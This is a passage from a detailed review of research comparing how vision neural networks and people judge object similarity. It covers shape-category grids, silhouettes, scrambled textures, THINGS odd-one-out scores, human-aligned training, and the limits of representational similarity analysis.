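To check how people perceived the images, the researchers had four people arrange set A on a screen by similarity and sixteen others arrange set B, once by the meaning of the objects and once by their perceived shape. In set B, the two sets of judgements had a correlation of 0.006, so shape and meaning were independent in people's judgements as well as by design. In set A, the correlation was 0.475, even though the grid was balanced.

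The overlap in set A has at least two possible explanations. Animals may share aspects of shape that "bar-like" and "blob-like" don't describe, such as a head at one end, or people may have found it hard to ignore what the objects were when arranging them by shape. With only four people, it is difficult to tell. Zeman and colleagues used partial correlation on set A to remove the overlap from their later comparisons.

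They also tested whether a simple classifier could identify shape and category from GIST, the coarse summary of stripes and layout. To test category in set A, for example, they trained it on bar-like objects and tested it on blob-like ones. It identified shape correctly 87.5% of the time in set A and 69% in set B. It identified category correctly 37.5% of the time in set A and 10% in set B, below the 50% and about 17% expected from guessing. Chance could explain the shortfall in set A, where the classifier got 12 of the 32 images right and guessing would get about 16.

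### Category information in the last layers

Zeman and colleagues then compared people's arrangements with four networks trained on ImageNet: CaffeNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), computing a similarity matrix for every layer and its rank correlation with people's shape matrix and, separately, their category matrix.

Most first layers already matched the shape judgements better than chance, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.24 in set A and 0.24 to 0.36 in set B. None matched the category judgements. Correlations with category stayed at or below the threshold for statistical significance through most of each network, rose in the last few layers and peaked in the final one. The final layers had these correlations:

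| Network | Set A, shape | Set A, category | Set B, shape | Set B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.34 to 0.42 for category in set A, which fits three of the networks but not ResNet50, whose value is 0.22.

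These results rule out the idea that the networks' late layers sort objects only by shape. Shape and category were unrelated in set B, so shape can't explain the category correlations there. But those correlations, 0.24 to 0.37, are modest. They account for about 6% to 14% of the variation in the ranks, and without a noise ceiling it is unclear how much more a perfect model could explain. The final layers also still reflected shape, and in CaffeNet they reflected it more strongly than category in both sets. The researchers point out that their shape matrices came from people's judgements, which reflect abstract properties of shape. They would have expected a larger drop in the final layers with basic low-level features.

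Three of the four networks' results for set B came from an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016). Kubilius and colleagues interpreted them more cautiously, writing that abstract category information was available only "to a limited extent", whereas Zeman and colleagues concluded that networks represent category independently of shape. The results are consistent with both conclusions, since information can be independent of shape and still be weak. Zeman and colleagues mainly added ResNet50, set A and the comparison with brain recordings.

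In those recordings, shape information decreased and category information increased from the first visual area to the front of the ventral temporal cortex, a region that responds selectively to categories. The networks' final layers matched this region best. In set A, they still matched it after the researchers removed the effect of shape, but in set B, category did not explain the region's responses significantly better than shape did.

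The grid balances shape but not texture, so texture remains a possible confound. Guinea pigs have fur and wooden spoons don't, even in greyscale. GIST should register some differences in texture, so its failure to predict category is mildly reassuring, but it is a crude summary of an image. ImageNet training treats every class as separate, so the labels don't group guinea pigs with slugs. If a network gives similar outputs for different animals, this is probably because the animals share visual features, which could include eyes and legs as well as fur or skin.

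### Matching people without any category

Earlier experiments by Kubilius and colleagues show why similarity in shape can't simply be treated as low-level similarity. One experiment used nine invented shapes, combining each of three overall proportions (tall, square and wide) with each of three styles (spiky, smooth and cube-like). People judged shapes of the same style to be alike even when their proportions differed, although the difference in pixels depended mostly on the proportions.

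Suppose a tall spiky shape must be matched with either a tall smooth one or a wide spiky one. Pixel similarity favours the tall smooth shape, but people would usually pick the wide spiky one. In such conflicts, the upper layers of three networks matched people's judgements more than pixel similarity, while hand-designed descriptors such as HOG mostly matched pixel similarity. The shapes are meaningless, so neither people nor networks could have been using familiar categories such as "animal" or "tool". A network can therefore agree with people rather than with pixel similarity without sharing any concept of what the objects are.

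The pattern also appeared with six invented fonts of six unrecognisable letters each. Letters from the same font shared a style but varied in outline. People rated how similar the letters were, and the networks explained as much of the variation in the ratings as any model could be expected to. Simple pixel-based models captured only the physical form.

Kubilius and colleagues also asked whether three networks could name 61 common objects when shape was the only clue. The networks named about 80% to 90% of colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% for greyscale drawings and by a further 30% for silhouettes, but was still far better than guessing. People who saw each image for a tenth of a second also did much worse on silhouettes. In some errors, the networks named an object with a similar shape, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but other errors were hard to explain, such as "whistle"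 for a lion.

Networks' success with silhouettes, which in 2016 looked like good evidence that they recognise objects by shape much as people do, may have depended on local features such as a pointed ear or the curve of a tail. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes so that the local features survived but the overall form did not. People were sensitive to the rearrangement, but the networks tested were not.

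### Same features, different arrangement

Scrambling an object's interior provides a similar test for texture. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) used computer-generated images with much the same visual features as a natural image, but in the wrong places. A scrambled dog might still have fur, eyes and a nose without forming a dog. Because the features match, an observer can distinguish the original from its scrambled versions only by how the features are arranged.

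An odd-one-out test works well for checking whether a network's layer represents how features fit together. Suppose the three images are an intact dog and two different scrambles of it. People will group the two scrambles and pick the intact dog as the odd one out. If the layer represents only which features are present, the three embeddings will be about equally similar, so the network's pick will be close to random and will match people's about a third of the time.

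People were very sensitive to the arrangement of features in objects and scenes, but not in textures. This is as expected, since gravel still looks like gravel when its parts are rearranged. Representations in networks trained on ImageNet did not distinguish intact objects from scrambled ones as people did.

Using brain recordings, Jagadeesh and Gardner found that category-selective regions of the human visual cortex didn't distinguish intact objects from scrambles either, although they did distinguish one category from another. People must therefore use more than the average response of those regions. In his dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), Jagadeesh suggests that the visual cortex supplies a broad set of complex features, and that attention and task demands select and combine them.

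A layer could therefore match a category-selective brain region well but not match people's choices. It could also separate dogs from cars in a grid like set B by using collections of dog-like and car-like features. Such a layer would have the kind of category information that Zeman and colleagues found, which shape can't explain, but it would represent a jumble of dog parts much like a dog.

More recent networks do better when arrangement matters. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images made from the same patches, arranged to show objects of different categories. For example, the patches might form a rabbit in one image and a teapot in the other. The two images have almost identical local texture, so a network has to use the arrangement to label both correctly.

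DINOv2 and two models trained to match images with text, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, scored highest. To check whether the seams between patches revealed the answer, the researchers also tested a network that can use only small patches, and it scored no better than chance. So the insensitivity that Jagadeesh and Gardner observed is specific to certain networks and training methods.

### Silhouettes, crosses and a contradiction

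In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and tested people and more than 200 networks. According to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, some images were solid black silhouettes and others were patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline. A third type filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed the overall outline.

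No network reproduced the human pattern of success and failure across all these conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Models trained on both images and text were generally more human-like than conventional ones, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or showed it in isolation.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals and objects easily, but most networks failed. They labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail (Deutschlandfunk, 2026). ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) reports that the journal quoted Biyu He as saying current vision models do not fully resemble humans, despite their training on huge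 numbers of photographs taken by people.

The wrong labels are fairly reasonable, because a cat-shaped field of crosses has both a cat's outline and a pattern like chain mail, and the network has to give one answer. The label shows which clue influenced the answer more, but the network may still have encoded the other. If the experimenters had used a triplet of two cats and a car, all filled with crosses, texture could not have separated them. A network that labels all three "chain mail" might still place the cats closest together.

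People can also classify objects by either shape or texture when asked. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, researchers gave objects the texture of another object and told people which of the two to use. When the outline was the only clue to shape, people identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. Five networks, given no instruction, gave the shape label in 35% of trials and the texture label in 27%. Relative to shape, the networks relied on texture more than people did, but they gave neither label in the remaining 38% of trials.

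Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about silhouettes a month before the *iScience* study. They tested 45 models on tasks inspired by Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise parts into wholes. In one task, the models assigned each of 80 silhouettes to one of 16 categories. Ten people in an earlier experiment had averaged 71.9% on these images, and 34 of the models scored higher. With only 80 images the scores are imprecise, but for about a dozen models the entire 95% confidence interval lies above the human average.

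Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the models answered. Athreya and Malladi gave models that reply in text a list of the 16 possible answers, which excluded "chain mail". For networks that produce only embeddings, they averaged the embeddings of other silhouettes in each category and chose the category whose average was closest to the new image's embedding. ResNet-50, a conventional ImageNet classifier, scored 73.8% this way, so its embeddings contained usable information about silhouettes, but this doesn't show that it would label them correctly unaided. The human baselines also differ, since ten people who averaged 72% are a lower baseline than the people in Kato and colleagues' study, who recognised silhouettes reliably.

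Accuracy on silhouettes doesn't show whether a model sees them as people do, so Athreya and Malladi also measured error consistency, or whether models and people fail on the same images:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

"Agreement" here means that the model and the person are both right or both wrong. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means their errors coincide no more often than expected by chance.

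Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489. Of the 34 models that beat the average human accuracy, only four reached this κ: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. SigLIP was more accurate than CLIP on the silhouettes (83.8% against 75.0%), but its pattern of errors was less like people's (κ of 0.365 against 0.453).

Most of these tests measure recognition rather than similarity. To name a silhouette, a model only has to choose between categories, so a correct name is little evidence of whether it places a cat closer to a dog than to a chair. Athreya and Malladi did include two odd-one-out tasks, one with three patches of colour and the other with three photographs from THINGS. DINOv2 matched people on 70% of the colour triplets but only 43% of the photo triplets, while CLIP matched them on 51% and 50%. A model's agreement with people about colour was therefore a poor predictor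 of its agreement about objects. But the two tasks used different images, so they don't show how either model would choose if colour and category conflicted within a triplet.

### Grids or selected photographs?

A grid gives the experimenter tighter control than a search does. The triplets that Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues selected are balanced only for the VGG-16 layers their program used. In set B, shape and category are independent by construction, and people's judgements confirm this. Experimenters can test a new network on the same images without checking whether the balance still holds, because no network was used to select them.

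Set B has only one image for each combination of shape and category, which is a serious drawback because its results for long animals depend on a single picture. If that animal has unusually dark fur, the test can't separate the effect of shape from that of brightness. Several images per combination would help, and so would an analysis that treats the images as a sample of all the images the experimenter could have used.

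Some combinations of shape and category don't exist. An animal can be long or round, but a spoon needs a handle and a bowl can't be shaped like a pencil. Grids therefore suit broad categories such as animals and tools, whose members vary widely in shape. They can't show whether a model shares narrower concepts such as "spoon", which are partly defined by shape. Removing the effect of shape could remove part of such a concept.

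The images are also unlike those on which people and models normally agree. Set B has no backgrounds or colour, and silhouettes have no interior detail. A network may fail on a cat made of crosses partly because its training data contained nothing similar. Success with isolated greyscale objects also doesn't show that a network would favour category over a misleading background, as in Lampinen and Greff's example of the fox, starfish and cat.

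An experimenter could combine the two approaches by filling each cell of a grid with several ordinary photographs, which would balance shape and category by design. Colour, texture and background would still vary, but the experimenter could measure them for each pair of images and include them in the regression. This would require a larger search for photographs than either method alone, because each photograph would need to fit a cell and the set would need to vary enough in the other properties to estimate their effects.

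## What drives agreement on ordinary photographs

Most published scores for how well models agree with people come from ordinary photographs rather than grids or silhouettes. Objects of the same kind tend to look alike in these photographs, so researchers have tried to infer from the choices what the agreement depends on.

In an early comparison, Jozwik and colleagues (2017) tested AlexNet and VGG-16 against people's similarity judgements of 92 object images. People made these judgements by arranging the images on a screen, as Muttenthaler and colleagues recount in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*. The networks explained the judgements better than models built from visible features, but not better than models built from category labels. Category labels contain no information about colour or outline, so the category models' success suggests that people arranged the images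 largely by kind, but it doesn't show why the networks agreed with them.

### Scores on THINGS

Networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately match people's odd-one-out choices hardly any better. On THINGS, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training mattered more. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives got quite different agreement scores, while networks of different designs got similar scores when they shared an objective. Networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, matched people substantially better.

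The researchers also sorted the triplets by the property that made one image the odd one out for people. Networks' embeddings contained the information needed for triplets about animals or food, but much less of the information needed for those about sports equipment or things associated with royalty. Image statistics could explain this, since many animals share fur and eyes, while a crown looks nothing like a throne. But ImageNet also contains many animals, so the difference may have arisen because the networks were trained on more of them.

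A later paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gives scores for several widely used vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches and compare the patches with one another. The last column shows the score after a program reweighted the embeddings to fit human choices.

| Model | Training | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
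| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 34.8% | 44.4% |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 40.6% | 61.0% |
| SigLIP | Matching images with text | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet without labels | 46.8% | 56.8% |
| DINOv2 | A larger set without labels | 51.2% | 60.5% |

ViT-L's original score is barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing and far below the noise ceiling of 66.7%. This may be partly because the researchers used embeddings from the second-to-last layer, although the earlier paper had found that the class outputs of standard classifiers matched people better. Unadjusted models still score far below the ceiling in more recent work, such as Athreya and Malladi's 2026 tests.

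Pixel similarity can't account for much of this agreement. In Vera's comparison, it correlated at only 0.15 with human similarity judgments on THINGS. If image statistics explain the scores, they must be more complex ones that networks learn in training, such as the texture of fur or the outline of a bottle.

Reweighting raised most scores a great deal. A larger version of SigLIP went from 44.2% to 61.7%, or from about a third to about 85% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling. As in any linear probing, the program used human choices to set the weight of each part. Those choices came from ordinary triplets, so the program could have increased the weight of "green" as easily as that of "plant". The higher scores therefore don't establish that the network and people use similar information.

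Other data in the same paper suggest that the reweighting mostly increased the weight of broad categories. The researchers applied the reweighted embeddings to the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. For photographs of many kinds of object, SigLIP's correlation with people rose from 0.386 to 0.703. Within single categories, such as fruits or furniture, it rose only from 0.329 to 0.430, and DINOv2's fell slightly. If people compare one chair with another largely by appearance, stronger weights for colour and texture should have helped within categories too.

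### From 20 million choices to 70 dimensions

Mahner and colleagues tried to identify the properties behind a network's choices by treating VGG-16 like a participant in the THINGS experiment. They ran 24,102 photographs through the network, 13 of each object, and took the embeddings from its second-to-last layer. Then they drew 20 million random triplets. In each one, they paired the two images whose embeddings had the largest dot product and recorded the remaining image as the odd one out. For the human data, they used the 4.7 million choices already collected.

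The researchers fitted an embedding to each set of choices with VICE, which started from 150 dimensions and kept 70 for the network and 68 for people. Two experts looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension and labelled the dimension visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. For example, "round" is a visual dimension, "food" is semantic, and "green and organic" is mixed. The experts belonged to the researchers' laboratory but didn't know which dimensions came from people. They agreed on about 82% of the labels, and a third rater settled the rest.

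Most of people's dimensions were semantic, and only a few were mixed. VGG-16 and four other networks had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The visual bias was even stronger in VGG-16's convolutional layers.

A dimension can exist without affecting many choices, so Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time and recalculated the probability of each choice. Suppose a triplet shows a lime, a frog and a tomato. On a "green" dimension, the lime has a value of 1, the frog 2 and the tomato 0. On a "food" dimension, the lime and the tomato each have a value of 1 and the frog 0. The dot products are then 2 for the lime and the frog, 1 for the lime and the tomato, and 0 for the frog and the tomato. The softmax rule turns these into a probability of 0.67 that the tomato is the odd one out.

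That probability falls to 0.21 without the "green" dimension and rises to 0.79 without the "food" dimension. "Green" has the larger effect, so it is the most relevant dimension for this triplet. A person who gives more weight to "food" would probably reject the frog.

The researchers repeated this for 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions most often decided people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions most often decided VGG-16's. This difference was even greater than the difference in the labels. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same image based on different dimensions. An agreement score would still count these triplets as successes.

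The network's similarity matrix and people's correlated at 0.55 overall, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. Explaining 95% of that shared variation took 40 of the network's dimensions, so the agreement doesn't come from just a few well-matched concepts.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Labelling a dimension from its top photographs brings back the original confound. If the top photographs all show dogs, a rater will probably call the dimension semantic, even if the network is responding to fur. The labels may therefore make the network look more semantic than it is, in which case Mahner and colleagues underestimated its visual bias. People's dimensions could have the same problem, so the labels alone can't show that people judged by kind.

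Comparing matched dimensions gives better evidence. Both people and VGG-16 had a dimension that looked like "animal", but some animals with high values on people's dimension had very low values on the network's. The network's dimension also had high values for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, and mesh may resemble scales or feathers. The network's dimension therefore only approximated the concept of an animal.

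The usual tools for interpreting networks had not revealed this problem. Mahner and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most affected each dimension, and used an image generator to create pictures with very high values on it. They also changed the colour, shape or background of photographs and checked whether the dimensions responded as expected. The results all seemed to confirm the labels. These checks could show that an "animal" dimension responded to animals, but only a comparison with people showed which animals it missed and what else it included.

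Mahner and colleagues also checked their finding with text embeddings, in case the raters were biased, and found a similar pattern of visual bias.

The bias also varies between models. It was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captioned images, than in VGG-16, but it didn't disappear. Mahner and colleagues suggest that training on text, or on larger and more varied data, might bring networks closer to people. CLIP had both advantages over VGG-16, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

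### Dimensions that many models share

Different networks might arrive at some of the same dimensions even if those dimensions merely summarised the appearance of their training photographs. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, from May 2026, examined which dimensions recur across 162 models, using 22,248 photographs from THINGS. For each model, the researchers computed a similarity matrix and broke it down into 50 non-negative dimensions. They then matched each dimension with its closest counterpart in every other model and averaged the squared cosines, correcting for chance. This "universality" score ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that every model had an identical dimension.

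Online participants labelled 1,059 of the dimensions after looking at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They saw a shared concept in 80% of the most universal dimensions, sometimes together with a shared appearance. Analyses with word embeddings and WordNet supported these labels.

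This is consistent with the visual bias that Mahner and colleagues found, because a dimension can recur across many models without having much influence in any of them. When the researchers removed dimensions one at a time, the universal ones contributed no more to a model's similarity matrix than the others did. The models therefore share a set of fairly conceptual dimensions, but their similarity matrices depend just as much on dimensions that they don't share and that people mostly can't interpret.

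The researchers also tested the dimensions against human odd-one-out choices. They split each model's dimensions into a more universal half, which matched 42% of human choices, and a less universal half, which matched 37%. Guessing would match 33% and the noise ceiling was about 67%, so the more universal half covered roughly a quarter of the gap between guessing and the ceiling, and the less universal half about a tenth. Each half had only 25 dimensions, so neither figure is a full model's score. Across models, average universality and agreement with people had a correlation of 0.76.

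This is good evidence that the part of a network most like other networks is also the part most like people, but weaker evidence that this part is conceptual. The study supported the labels by measuring how consistently each dimension scored different photographs of the same object. Differences between objects accounted for about 78% of the variation on the most universal dimensions and about 29% on the least universal. But a visual dimension such as "yellow" would also give most photographs of bananas similar scores. Universality still correlated with agreement with people after the researchers controlled for this consistency, so something else about the shared dimensions must also contribute, and it could be conceptual or visual.

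Different networks can also share dimensions that aren't conceptual. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from all depths of various networks and found that the shared ones encode low-level image statistics as well as semantic properties. The 2026 study worked mainly with the second-to-last layer, and the shared dimensions it found in earlier layers were less semantic.

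### Agreement at three levels of abstraction

The random triplets in THINGS mix easy and hard comparisons. For the *Levels* data set, Muttenthaler and colleagues separated them. They showed ImageNet photographs to 473 people, and five people judged each triplet. In "coarse-grained" triplets, all three images came from different categories. In "fine-grained" triplets, all three came from the same category. In "class-boundary" triplets, two images shared a category and the third did not, as with the two dogs and the truck.

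The table shows how often some of the models matched the majority of people, as a share of triplets. AligNet, which appears in two rows, is a training method that uses human judgements.

| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
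| ViT-L with AligNet | 68.6% | 59.5% | 94.2% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 68.6% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| One person against the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

A single overall score could be misleading for ViT-L, which did better than a typical person on class-boundary triplets but barely better than guessing on coarse-grained ones. In class-boundary triplets, the two images of the same category usually look alike, and ViT-L had been trained to separate those categories. Visual similarity and this training don't help much with a coarse-grained triplet such as a lizard, a fern and a sheep, where people may group the two animals even though they don't look much alike.

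However, *Levels* didn't measure low-level similarity or decorrelate it from conceptual similarity, so a model could still match people on some coarse-grained triplets by colour or shape. People were also free to choose by appearance, and they disagreed more on coarse-grained and fine-grained triplets than on class-boundary ones.

The bottom row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. Some models scored higher, but that doesn't mean they judge similarity better than people do, because the human rate isn't the highest possible score.

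The results also suggest caution about VGG-16, which much of this research relies on. It matched people on only 64.6% of class-boundary triplets, while ResNet-50, trained on the same ImageNet categories, matched them on 91.9%. Findings about why VGG-16 makes its choices may not hold for newer networks, which is why the four additional networks in Mahner and colleagues' study matter.

### Training on human judgements

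AligNet is meant to give networks the broad structure that they lack. Muttenthaler and colleagues started with the large SigLIP model and reweighted its embeddings to fit people's choices on THINGS, including how divided people were likely to be. They used this "teacher" to sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters and drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. They then trained other networks to match the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet.

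After this training, all seven networks matched between 59.4% and 62.5% of human choices on THINGS, regardless of how they had started. They also became better at predicting which triplets people found difficult. The correlation between how evenly a network spread its three probabilities and how long people took on coarse-grained triplets was weak before this training and about 0.5 afterwards.

High agreement with people doesn't require much skill at recognising objects. A network trained from scratch on AligNet's triplets alone matched people on THINGS almost as well as the other AligNet networks did. But given one example of each ImageNet class, it classified only about 27% of photographs correctly, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP network of the same size. So a network can reproduce people's broad groupings without learning many of the distinctions within them.

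Since people's choices on THINGS are confounded, AligNet might have taught the networks to copy the image statistics that go with those choices. The researchers trained a control network that helps to check this. They trained it in the same way but did not fit its teacher to human choices. Any systematic difference between the two networks should therefore come from the human data.

To compare the two networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for pairs of photographs from the same ImageNet category on which the networks' similarity scores differed most. They took 100 pairs that the aligned network scored as much more similar than the control did, and 100 for which the reverse was true. Then 49 people rated how similar the two photographs in a pair were in content. Their ratings correlated at 0.641 with the aligned network's scores and at −0.122 with the control's. Every participant's average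 rating was higher for the pairs that the aligned network scored as more similar.

Choosing pairs on which the two networks disagree has the same purpose as choosing triplets in which low-level and high-level similarity diverge. On most pairs the networks probably give similar answers, so both would agree with people about equally, and their scores wouldn't show which network's similarities were closer to human judgement. Where the networks disagree, people's ratings can't match both.

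But the selected pairs have high similarity in one network and low similarity in the other, so the two networks' similarities are negatively related rather than independent. The same would be true of a set made up entirely of conflict triplets. Ratings that rise with one network's similarities will therefore tend to fall with the other's, so the −0.122 adds little information to the 0.641. It is also too small to distinguish reliably from zero (p = 0.087). Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues could estimate separate effects of low-level and high-level similarity because the two had a correlation of only 0.13 in their triplets. The disagreement test can show which network is closer to people's ratings on these pairs, but not how much each would contribute on ordinary ones.

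It also leaves open what the networks disagreed about. The researchers looked at examples and suggest that the control separated photographs that differed superficially, such as a colour and a black-and-white picture of a golf cart. They didn't measure colour, style or texture across the 200 pairs, although they easily could have. They also told participants to ignore superficial visual features, so the ratings show that the aligned network is closer to what people say when asked about content. Without that instruction, people might have given some weight to the missing colour, and the gap between the networks might have been smaller.

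With these reservations, the result is encouraging for AligNet. If the network had mainly learned to copy colour and texture from the human data, people trying to ignore such features should not have agreed with it so consistently. Each pair also came from within a single category, so recognising the category would not have been enough to produce this agreement.

### Judging names instead of pictures

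Researchers can remove image statistics altogether by giving a language model the names of three objects and asking for the odd one out. If the model picks "truck" from "dog, wolf, truck", the colours and backgrounds of particular photographs can't be the reason, because it received no images. Du and colleagues derived interpretable dimensions from the choices of both language models and models that received images. Some of the agreement with people on THINGS must therefore be possible without visual input.

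This control removes the photographs but not all information about appearance. A language model can learn from text that limes and frogs are green, and might group them for that reason. A names-only model that agrees with people may therefore be using similarity in concept or in appearance, though only as people describe it in writing.

Names also provide different amounts of information at each level of abstraction. A class-boundary triplet becomes trivial because two of the three names are identical, while in a fine-grained triplet all three names are the same, so the task is impossible. The control is most useful for coarse-grained triplets, on which the original vision models were furthest from people's judgments.

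Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two models that take both images and text, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on *Levels*. They showed each model three photographs in sequence and asked which was least similar to the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched people on 55.0% of coarse-grained triplets and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61.3%, ahead of every vision model that had not been trained on human judgements. The researchers conclude that both fall substantially short of the AligNet networks. This is true of coarse-grained triplets, but on fine-grained ones Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than five of the seven AligNet networks.

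Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. Both models also answered in writing, and their answers may draw on anything they know about the objects they recognise. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have identified a lizard, a fern and a sheep and then reasoned about the words. Giving it only the names from the coarse-grained triplets would test this. If it scored about 61% again, the photographs would have contributed little beyond the objects' identities. On fine-grained triplets, where all three objects have the same name, its 61.3% must come from other information in the photographs, such as pose, colour or setting.

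## What a passed test shows about shared concepts

"The model shares human concepts" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. The table lists four claims a researcher might make, starting with the weakest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Do decorrelated triplets supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with people more often than chance | Choices by people and the model on the same triplets | Yes, but so do ordinary triplets |
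| It agrees with people even when measured low-level similarity can't help | Triplets in which that measure doesn't predict the answer | Yes, for that measure |
| It still agrees on new images and when appearances change | Repeated tests with new photographs, drawings, silhouettes or swapped backgrounds | Partly, if the experimenter selects several sets |
| The same properties cause its choices and people's | Experiments that change one property and compare how the choices shift | Hardly at all |

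Editing images can provide evidence about what causes a choice. Suppose a triplet shows two dogs on grass and a sheep on snow. People and a model both reject the sheep 80% of the time, so their agreement looks perfect. An experimenter then edits the pictures to put the sheep on grass and one of the dogs on snow. If people still reject the sheep 78% of the time but the model does so only 30% of the time, the background was causing many of the model's choices and very few of people's.

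Selecting photographs can't replace this kind of edit because two photographs that differ in category also differ in pose, lighting and texture, and a decorrelation design balances only the measured properties. In Mahner and colleagues' analysis, people and VGG-16 chose the same image for different reasons in a sizable share of triplets, so matching choices can have different causes.

The results so far mostly support the weaker claims. In Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' experiment, similarity at VGG-16's last layer predicted people's choices even after controlling for an early layer. Zeman and colleagues found a similar result with their grids, which controlled for shape. The tests with silhouettes and rearranged patches showed that whether agreement survives a change of appearance depends on the model and the change.

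### How different systems can look alike

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed that two systems can have nearly the same similarity matrix while computing quite different things. Their simplest example uses birds, dogs, bicycles and airplanes. Each object is a point whose two coordinates stand for two visible features.

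In one system, the similarity of two objects depends only on the straight-line distance between their points and falls towards zero as the distance grows. In the other, it depends only on the cosine of the angle between the points, as seen from the origin, so two points in the same direction count as identical however far apart they are.

Dujmović and colleagues first compared the systems on birds and bicycles, with 50 objects of each kind clustered around the points (1, 8) and (8, 1). Then they did the same with dogs and planes, clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres of the clusters give these values:

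| Objects | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Dogs and planes | 9.9 | 1.00 |

Two birds are close together and lie in nearly the same direction, while a bird and a bicycle are far apart and lie in different directions. Both systems therefore give the two birds a high similarity and the bird and bicycle a low one, so the two similarity matrices correlate strongly. Dujmović and colleagues call this the mimic effect.

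The dogs and planes are just as far apart as the birds and bicycles, so the distance system still separates them. But they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle system doesn't separate them, and the correlation between the matrices is low. The score depends on the choice of images even though neither system has changed. The researchers call this the modulation effect.

The same thing would happen in a triplet task. With two birds and a bicycle, both systems would nearly always reject the bicycle. But they disagree when the triplet is a dog at (1, 1), another dog at (2, 0.5) and a plane at (8, 8). The distance system rejects the plane, while the angle system rejects the second dog because the cosine between the first dog and the plane is 1.

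Researchers use a decorrelation design to find cases like the dogs and planes, where two explanations give different answers. Such cases were easy to find here because the researchers had written both functions. But when researchers compare a network with a person, nobody knows all the functions they would need to separate.

### A single pixel that imitates a brain

Because points on a plane are very different from photographs, Dujmović and colleagues repeated the demonstration with neural networks. They trained one VGG-16 network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position revealed the category. The pixel was always in one position for dogs, another for ships, and so on. The networks trained on the marked copies learned to rely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it but doing little better than guessing without it.

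The researchers then chose the positions so that the distances between the dots correlated at over 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between categories. If that network placed cats near dogs, the cat dot went near the dog dot. On marked images, the dot-finding network's similarity matrix matched the ordinary network's almost as well as a second ordinary network's would have. The match was much worse when the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed them.

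The next simulation used recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques, which had seen 3,200 images from eight categories. This time the clue was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' similarity matrix as well as a network trained on ImageNet did.

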